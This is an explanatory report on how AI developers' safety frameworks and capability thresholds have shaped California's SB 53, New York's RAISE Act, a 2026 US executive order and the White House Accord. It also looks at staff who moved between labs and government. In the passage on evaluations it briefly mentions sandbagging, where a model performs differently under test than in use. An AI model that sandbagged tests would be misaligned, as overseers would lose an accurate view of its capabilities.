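# Independence of authorship when private AI safety frameworks become public standards

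## What is a safety framework, and how does a private text become a public standard?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have each published one. The companies wrote these documents for themselves and began following them voluntarily, but governments that want rules for the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, have started to build on them. Can a text that a company wrote to govern itself become a public rule without independent review first? And does it matter if the same people help write both?

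Most of this activity is still voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. Anthropic had hoped that such policies would "become voluntary industry standards or go on to inform AI laws", according to a company statement in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Since February 2026 its framework has also included recommendations for the whole industry alongside the company's own plans, and Anthropic uses these recommendations in its lobbying and policy work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, already describes company frameworks as a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the EU.

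### What the document contains

Frameworks use quite different vocabulary but share the same basic parts. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) lists these as a set of critical risks, thresholds for them, methods of testing, decisions about release and safeguards, and arrangements for governance and disclosure. The parts are easiest to follow in an example, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

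OpenAI tracks three risk areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. It deliberately leaves out many other harms, and tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to a harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. New means that nobody could cause the harm in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risk as a research area instead of tracking it. OpenAI made each of these choices, and a government that adopts the document's structure adopts them too.

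Each area has capability thresholds, levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices, meaning people with basic technical training, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could have got from any tool that existed in 2021. If OpenAI instead measured against today's tools, a new model could stay under the threshold simply because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help.

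Some thresholds are quantitative. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for AI that automates research can be reached if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. The February 2026 wording could also be read as requiring only that researchers become twice as productive, which is probably a lower bar. Readers pointed out the ambiguity, and Anthropic (2026) logged a clarification in April.

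A company needs tests, or evaluations, to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. This step involves more judgement than the thresholds suggest. A model may perform differently under test than in real use, a problem that researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes the problem or else assume a cautious upper bound. Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. When Anthropic looked back on its first year under its own policy, it reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic, which had written the policy and run the tests, also judged that the lapse posed minimal risk.

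If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI requires itself to put strong security and protection against misuse in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. On 1 September 2026 the company placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had been rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because the framework is voluntary, the company can choose to make it stricter or looser.

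Frameworks also specify who makes decisions. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, must also approve. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outsiders are involved mainly as reviewers of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. They must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they are free to publish their disagreements,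 but the policy gives them no power to stop a release or change a threshold.

### How a standard differs from a law

A company's safety framework is not a standard in the technical sense, though it might pass for one in everyday speech. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use the definition from ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies. It describes a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets out rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. A single company produces a framework, and that company's own leadership approves it. Americans use the term "voluntary consensus standard" for a text that a private body has produced through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal.

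The two kinds of document also change at different rates. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes affected only a footnote, while version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. A government that adopts a framework needs to know which version it is adopting.

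A standard also differs from a law. A law comes from a legislature, or from an agency acting on a legislature's authority, and the state can punish people who break it. No state fines a company merely for ignoring an ISO document. Companies follow standards because products have to fit together, because customers want a certificate, or because a contract requires it. But when a government cites a voluntary standard in legislation, it in effect turns the standard into a legal obligation, as Roberts and Ziosi explain. Regulators do this widely because it lets them use the expertise of the standards bodies without recreating complex specifications. World trade rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist.

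For questions of authorship, a public standard is any technical or procedural rule that a government issues, endorses or attaches legal effects to. A private text becomes a public standard when a government adopts it, and the government can adopt the substance without the wording. A private text can therefore have legal effects even though no legislator drafted any of it.

### Five routes to public force

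A private framework can become a public standard in five ways, which differ in how much of the original text survives and in who can still change it when it acquires public force.

The simplest way for a private text to become a public standard is for a legislature or agency to copy its wording into law. Much of American commercial law came about this way. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors, drafted the Uniform Commercial Code with a commission of state appointees, and state legislatures enacted it, often with local changes. Lawmakers can change any line before they vote, and the drafters' later revisions to their own copy don't change the law.

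With incorporation by reference, the government gives a private document legal force by citing it in a rule instead of reprinting it. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, does this in its rule on protective helmets, which lists particular editions of a private standard by year. The agency decides whether to cite a document and which edition to use, and it can write exceptions into its own rule, but the private body controls the wording of the standard. When that body publishes a new edition, the law does not change until the agency amends its rule.

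The EU prefers official endorsement with a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following an officially listed standard counts as complying with the law, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of the AI Act, for which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the standards. Following them is formally voluntary, and a company can prove compliance some other way, though this is usually harder. The standards organisations control the wording, but the European Commission can refuse to list the result. Many of these standards derive from ISO and IEC documents, so two sets of committees may have worked on a sentence before the Commission decides on it.

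A government can also let a company write its own framework and require the company to publish and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act does this for large developers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document, separate from its Preparedness Framework, explaining how its practices line up with the California act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic likewise keeps its own plain-language notion of catastrophic risk in its policy and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance papers. A company may therefore have one framework for the regulator and another for itself, and only the regulator's version need carry legal weight. The legislature decides which topics the text must cover, but the company decides what to write about them and can change it by publishing a new version. This route gives the company more control over a text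 the state can enforce than any other route does, and it is the only one that produces a different rule for each company.

Finally, companies can make a joint promise that a legislature later writes into law. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. California later made publication a legal duty, although its lawmakers did not enact the Seoul text itself. While an accord is voluntary, the parties can reword it among themselves and any company can withdraw. When a legislature codifies it, lawmakers decide the wording and are formally as free as they are with any other bill. By then, though, the companies have organised their work around the promise, so they have a strong reason to argue for wording that matches what they already do.

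### Who wrote it, who gains, who could say no

People who ask whether a public standard is independent of industry may be asking who wrote the text, who gains from its content, or who could have rejected it. These questions are easy to confuse.

A company's safety framework can include ideas from other organisations. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California and EU rules, OpenAI acknowledges drawing on a proposal for responsible scaling policies from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In footnotes to its Preparedness Framework, the company says that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's five criteria for risk areas and that two of OpenAI's internal reports parallel Anthropic's. A regulator that copied OpenAI's text would therefore also be copying ideas from METR and Meta. People worry most about overlapping authorship, where the same person or organisation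 helps write both the private framework and the public standard, at the same time or one after the other.

Writing a rule is separate from benefiting from it, because a company can benefit from a rule it did not help write and lose money under one it wrote. An author has a conflict of interest if a financial, career or institutional stake could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. The term describes the author's position, not the quality of the text.

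Independent review means that people who neither wrote the text nor gain from it examine it and have the power to reject it, either by refusing it or by sending it back. Review is weaker if the reviewers may only comment, however freely, or if an official who has the power to reject the text signs it without reading it.

A safety standard can have independent authors and still benefit one company and become a rule without review. In an invented case, two retired microbiologists with no ties to any AI company write a threshold for biological risk. It requires developers to run their tests in a type of secure laboratory that one large company already owns and its smaller rivals cannot afford. Ministry officials, who could have objected, copy the threshold into a rule just before the summer break without checking it.

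Suppose instead that Norvane's own staff write the same page. The ministry passes it to three examiners who have no stake in the company and can refuse the page. They refuse it twice before accepting a version that lets small firms rent laboratory time. Norvane's page comes from a less independent source, but it is the only one that independent people examined.

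## Which public AI rules have drawn on the developers' own frameworks?

The capability threshold has moved further from company documents into public rules than any other idea. In September 2023 it was a promise a company might make voluntarily. Two years later California passed SB 53, which lets the state fine a large developer for breaking that promise, although the developer still decides where to set the threshold. New York followed California closely. In 2026 the US federal government instead told an intelligence agency to set a threshold in secret, and its later accord with six companies contains no threshold.

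### The policies of 2023

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general account of the idea. METR had already been consulting several parties about such policies, so it is hard to say how much of the idea came from Anthropic and how much from METR. METR credited much of the content and design to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

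METR describes a responsible scaling policy as a statement of how capable a system the developer can safely handle with its current protections, and when it would have to stop. METR wanted each policy to cover five things: which test results would show that it is unsafe to go on, what protections would contain the danger, how the company will catch early warning signs, whether it will pause if the protections aren't ready, and how outsiders can check that the company kept its word and isn't changing the policy in a hurry.

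One of METR's example thresholds was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the biology of a weapon. Its developer must be confident that no user can get that help from it and that nobody can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the system. If the developer can't be confident of the first, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't be confident of the second, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves.

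METR allowed one exception. A company might continue scaling if its rivals were scaling in a way that looked unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on its policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant "AI Safety Level", its name for a tier of capability. It said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and would like all frontier developers to adopt one.

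METR edited its page in October 2023 to say that it had designed these policies as a first step for companies rather than for policymakers, after readers worried that it was presenting them as a good substitute for regulation. It also thought that regulators should not "simply copy" the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves. It did hope that regulators would have existing practices to start from and people to hire, and both hopes came true.

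Politicians were interested from the start. METR's first footnote cites a press release from a California state senator, probably Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. That autumn the UK government issued guidance listing nine processes for frontier AI companies, the first of which was "Responsible Capability Scaling". Under it, companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be ready to pause development or deployment if the mitigations weren't in place. This was nearly the same as METR's scheme, including the pause. The government was now recommending to every frontier developer what one company had adopted for itself, though with no penalty for ignoring it.

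### Seoul moves the threshold from capability to risk

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 kept the threshold set in advance and the readiness to stop, but changed the threshold to measure residual risk. Under the fourth commitment, as quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), companies will develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

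Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. METR had separated the question of whether a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability from the question of whether the company's protections are good enough for such a model. An outsider who sees the test result can answer the first question without trusting the company's opinion of its own safeguards. The Seoul wording combines both questions into one judgement, which the company makes. A developer could see a worrying test result, decide that its filters would catch nearly all the misuse, and conclude that it had never reached the threshold.

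In practice, most companies went back to capability thresholds when they wrote their frameworks, although some start from outcomes. Those developers name an intolerable result, write scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring it about, and test whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded, explains the preference for capabilities in the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum concedes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, but argues that it is a closer one than computing power, the measure that legislators tend to prefer.

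METR compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also kept the pause, at least on paper, by setting conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's mitigations fell short.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice from each of its peers would score 54%. The low scores may partly reflect a demanding marking scheme, but the gap between the two figures is harder to attribute to the scheme, because at least one company already follows each practice behind the higher figure. The assessment also found commitments so vague that a reader often can't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept them. Vague commitments matter little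 in a voluntary document, but California was about to make such documents enforceable.

### How SB 53 works

California's first attempt was stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also by Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a state court could in principle have decided that a company had set the wrong risk threshold. The bill passed both chambers in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

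SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has no such ban. Its core provision requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of topics. The second is how it defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets these thresholds, and the statute provides no others for this purpose.

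Two law firms, Mayer Brown (2025) and ZwillGen, have summarised the main duties. Split between the legislature and the company, the work looks like this:

| Subject | What the legislature wrote | What it left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier models are those above 10^26 training operations; the framework duty falls on their developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing |
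| Catastrophic risk | A definition | Nothing |
| Thresholds | A duty to describe them | Where they sit, how many tiers there are, which tests count |
| Safeguards | A duty to describe them | Which ones, and how strong |
| Revision | A yearly review, and publication of changes with reasons within 30 days | Whether the new text is stricter or looser |
| Serious incidents | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | How it finds out about them |
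| Breach | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | How much it promises in the first place |

The last row matters most because it gives companies a reason to write the kind of commitment that the scoring exercise found too vague to check. Suppose one developer writes that it will halt training if a model solves more than half the problems on a named virology test, and another writes that it will take appropriate measures in response to elevated results. Both models then solve 60% of the problems, and both companies carry on training. The attorney general, who enforces the act, has an obvious case against the first company and almost none against the second, so a lawyer advising either company would recommend the second wording.

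The rules also create some pressure towards stronger frameworks. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new text and its reasons, so journalists and rivals will notice. Companies must also explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so a good outside standard could one day strengthen every framework. Few such standards exist for now, and the industry itself supplies the consensus practices.

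The one numerical threshold that legislators wrote came from another government. The line of 10^26 operations, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, is the one President Biden used in his executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded, and the EU's AI Act uses a line ten times lower. Unlike the thresholds that companies write in their own frameworks, the 10^26 line determines which developers the act covers, and it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum considers it a weaker guide to risk than the companies' thresholds. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology will assess each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but that review does not cover the companies' thresholds.

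An earlier version of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information about developers' safety practices. According to one of the official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to publish a "safety and security protocol" that described their testing procedures "in specific detail". From 2030, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they had substantially complied with the protocol, and the auditor would have had to send a summary to the attorney general. Legislators cut the audit in one round of amendments and replaced the detailed protocol with the present framework in another. The final list of topics includes the use of third parties to assess risk, but companies only have to describe that use.

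Audits would not have made the text independent. An auditor under the early version would have compared the company's conduct with the company's own protocol, and could not have objected that the protocol was too weak. Still, an outsider could have said that a developer had broken its own rule. As enacted, the state has to find that out from incident reports, from whistleblowers (whom the act protects), and from summaries of the risks of internal use that companies send in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services. The act exempts those summaries from the state's public records law.

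Of METR's five elements, California kept thresholds, protections and testing, but let companies decide the details of each. It added a legal duty for companies to comply with their frameworks, which METR's scheme had lacked. It did not require companies to pause, but a company that has promised a pause must keep that promise for as long as it remains in the framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the California pattern. The bill that legislators passed that June included a ban, much like the one in SB 1047, on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law into line with SB 53. As in California, large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and they write the thresholds themselves. New York requires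 them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and it set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Illinois went further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The other recent state laws it describes require transparency plans and incident reports. California's legislators cut a similar audit requirement in 2025, but they have since moved part of the way back with laws, signed in October 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation concerns who may audit, so whether auditors can challenge a company's thresholds will depend on what the laws ask them to examine.

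### A secret federal threshold

The US government came to the subject through concerns about computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software security flaws. The announcement alarmed officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

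Companies influenced Trump's AI cybersecurity order before he signed it, according to reporting collected in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May after pressure from industry insiders. The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before its release. Some industry officials reportedly pushed for 14 days, and the final order set 30. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and that he worried it would stifle American companies' lead in the global race.

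Press accounts have also credited the AI companies with helping to design the testing scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports only part of that claim. Section 3(a), which covers the testing, instructs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others from the Department of War. Section 3(a) does not list developers among those consulted, and mentions them only as people with whom officials may share the assessments, "as appropriate".

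Developers do have a role in section 3(b), which directs officials to design a voluntary framework for access "with AI developers". Through it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early use of it. Under the order, companies therefore help write the access arrangements but have no formal part in setting the threshold. The NSA may have consulted them informally, but outsiders can't tell because the benchmarks are secret.

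Lawyers disagree on whether "such a determination" in 3(a) means setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model is over it. Ropes & Gray (2026) say the NSA director, not a civilian standards body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the final say on the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) says the phrase gives the director the power to designate individual models. On either reading, the decision lies with one official who doesn't work for a developer.

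The scheme is not mandatory, though some accounts call it that. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, which may come before its public release, though news reports tend to count back from the public release.

In California, companies choose the thresholds and anyone can read them, whereas the federal government sets its own threshold and keeps it classified. Cooley's lawyers contrast this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public. A developer whose model crosses the federal threshold may show it to the government for up to 30 days but has no duty to add a safeguard or to pause, a much milder consequence than the policies of 2023 envisaged.

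The order gave officials 60 days to set this up, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 1 August 2026. Officials finished the testing framework in August and went over it with companies, but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that month that smaller AI labs were unhappy about Washington's private rulebook. Unlike a large developer whose staff have gone through the framework with officials, a start-up that has never seen it can't plan a release around it.

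On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts the aim of reviewing frontier models but objects to the confidentiality. Before the order was final, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Engadget that an administration could use security as a pretext to block or handicap a model for political reasons, and that an opaque procedure would make this possible. The danger is limited because the scheme is voluntary, but a developer that hopes for government contracts may not feel very free to refuse.

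There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. If the government publishes a test of hacking ability, developers can train models to do well or badly on it, and attackers learn which skills the government fears most. That argument applies to the test questions but is much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as who can see a model, how officials protect trade secrets, or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

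### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five days later, Trump announced a body to coordinate federal policy on the subject. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has published its own safety framework, did not sign.

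The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The companies set out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes what doesn't.
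3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and sees that the company deals with problems.

None of the Accord's layers includes a capability threshold. The companies agree to monitor what their models can do, but the Accord doesn't specify which results would oblige them to act. Of the ideas in METR's 2023 page, it omits the pause but keeps the monitoring and the checks on that monitoring. It strengthens the checks by adding an outside auditor, which California had dropped from its law a year earlier.

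"As intended" presumably means as the company intended, so the auditor would be comparing the controls with the company's own aims. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document contains no technical standards for what an auditor must test and doesn't say who the auditors will be. The article also defends the general approach. Banks and manufacturers routinely pay for independent testing so that managers aren't the only judges of their own controls, and a regulator who tried to prescribe every safeguard for frontier AI would soon be out of date. These are good reasons to hire auditors, but they don't settle who should write the standard the auditors use.

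Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and provides for no penalties or supervising agency. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former official who negotiated security agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, criticizes the wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. According to the article, a government lawyer would strike both words from a real agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken them. The article finds one firm "will", in the promise to meet regularly "to establish standards and best practices". This is slightly unfair, since the companies also write that they "are committed" to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. But the promise to write standards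 together is still the firmest in the document, and it matters most for authorship.

Crowell & Moring's lawyers warn that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development.

The Accord's signatories also wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. This is not a commitment, and Crowell & Moring reads it as the signatories declining to support a law for now. But the steps that might be codified are the Accord's own. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already includes many of the same principles, such as internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation.

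The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met members of the president's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to the White House statement that CNA quotes, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to put its technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

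The order of these steps lets the companies write the first draft. They must have auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor could comment on the standards, though companies don't have to ask. The Super Intelligence Force must report to the president on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by 1 February 2027. The government's assessment is therefore due one day after the companies' standards.

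## Who has written for both the developers and the government?

The signatories of the Accord will write their standards openly, as companies. A company's contribution is harder to see when it comes through a person who has worked for both a developer and the government. Journalists and campaigners have named several such people in the US and the UK. In each case it matters whether the person had ties to a developer while officials were drafting the public text, and whether any wording or idea in that text can be traced to the private one. The overlap may also have an ordinary explanation, usually that very few people know the subject.

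A job that someone takes in 2026 can't explain how a company's sentences got into a 2025 law. The hope of getting such a job could have influenced what the person wrote in 2025, but that is very hard to prove or disprove.

### From developer to government

Paul Christiano has the longest record of work on both sides. He led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. In September 2023 METR credited him with much of the content and design of responsible scaling policies. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in April 2024 when the US Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and then CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) still lists him in the job.

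Christiano, a main author of the private template, became a government official working on the same subject about seven months later. But British officials put "Responsible Capability Scaling" at the top of their guidance in autumn 2023, half a year before he joined any government, and the one he joined was not Britain's. METR had published the idea on its website, where anyone could read it.

Christiano's influence is more likely to appear in the draft guidance on the misuse of AI models that the US institute published in July 2024. In it, the institute asked developers to anticipate dangerous capabilities and plan how they would manage the risk before deployment, which is close to METR's scheme. However, the institute published the draft under its own name and invited public comment, so an outsider can't tell which parts Christiano wrote, if any. The leading developers had also signed the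 Seoul commitments two months earlier, so any drafter would have been familiar with the idea.

Christiano wrote in an October 2023 essay that he expected responsible scaling policies to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have had serious reservations about them otherwise. By his own account, then, he wanted the idea to influence regulation. He had left OpenAI three years before he joined the government, and Anthropic's trustees hold no stake in the company. His attachment to his own scheme is still a real source of bias, and selling shares would not remove it.

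Jade Leung is the comparable figure in Britain. She worked on governance at OpenAI before she joined the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer, she is now the institute's chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister on AI. While at OpenAI she was a lead author of a 2023 paper on how governments should regulate frontier AI, so she published her views on regulation before she took a government job. The British government did not name the drafters of its 2023 guidance, so her part in later British policy is as hard to isolate as Christiano's in American policy.

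Collin Burns wrote nothing for the government because he barely began the job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI who had reportedly given up equity to take the post, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. According to the department's milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when it picked someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

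If the Post is right, officials treated a past employer as disqualifying before Burns had made any decisions. It's not clear that they were worried about conflicts of interest in general, given their quarrel with that particular company. His replacement, Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after about three months. The centre has had no permanent head since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Fall may have left for unrelated reasons, but a government that rules out former lab staff has far fewer candidates to choose from.

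### From government to developer

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, moved in the opposite direction. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Cuéllar led the group with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, and it issued its final report in June 2025. Dastin (2026) notes in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the report informed the passage of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

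Less than four months later, on 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He said the company's leadership had shown "a genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of its work on society. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments. In Anthropic's announcement he called the company the most consequential place to shape the terms on which AI advances.

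Cuéllar's known ties to Anthropic came after the law, so they did not overlap with its drafting. The content of SB 53 also doesn't suggest that the report he led brought a company's preferences into the law. The working group had favoured third-party evaluation, but legislators cut the yearly audit from the bill. The law therefore departs from the report on the point where a critic would most like it to be stronger.

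The overlap is easier to find afterwards, on the private side. SB 53 makes Anthropic's safety framework enforceable. The board has to consult the Trust before changing that framework, and Cuéllar was one of four trustees during most of the 2026 revisions, so the company presumably consulted him, or at least his colleagues, on some of them. He had helped prepare for the law and then had a say in a document that it enforces. His expertise is enough to explain this, since a company that wants trustees who understand frontier AI policy would naturally approach the man who had just led California's study of it. The arrangement now deserves more attention because California will begin reviewing the act's definitions by January 2027 and Cuéllar's job is now to manage Anthropic's relations with governments.

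Dean Ball's case is less clear, partly because people disagree about what he wrote. A policy writer, he joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025 as a senior adviser on AI. The administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of federal policies on AI, on 23 July. On 11 August he announced that he was leaving for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new team, Strategic Futures. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* reports that the team will work on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, the labour market, and relations between AI companies and governments.

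Outlook Business calls Ball the plan's primary author, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls him its architect. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, also says in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he primarily drafted it. But according to SmarterX, which publishes commentary on the AI business, three officials who worked with Ball told the New York Post that he had exaggerated his role, and described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored.

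None of these accounts comes from a neutral party. The officials were warning OpenAI that hiring Ball could hurt its relations with the White House, so they had a reason to understate his role, while a campaign against the revolving door has a reason to overstate it. Ball gave his own account of the plan in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an exit interview from a few weeks after he left. To judge whether a person carried a company's ideas into a public document, one must first know how much of the document that person wrote, and government documents rarely record that.

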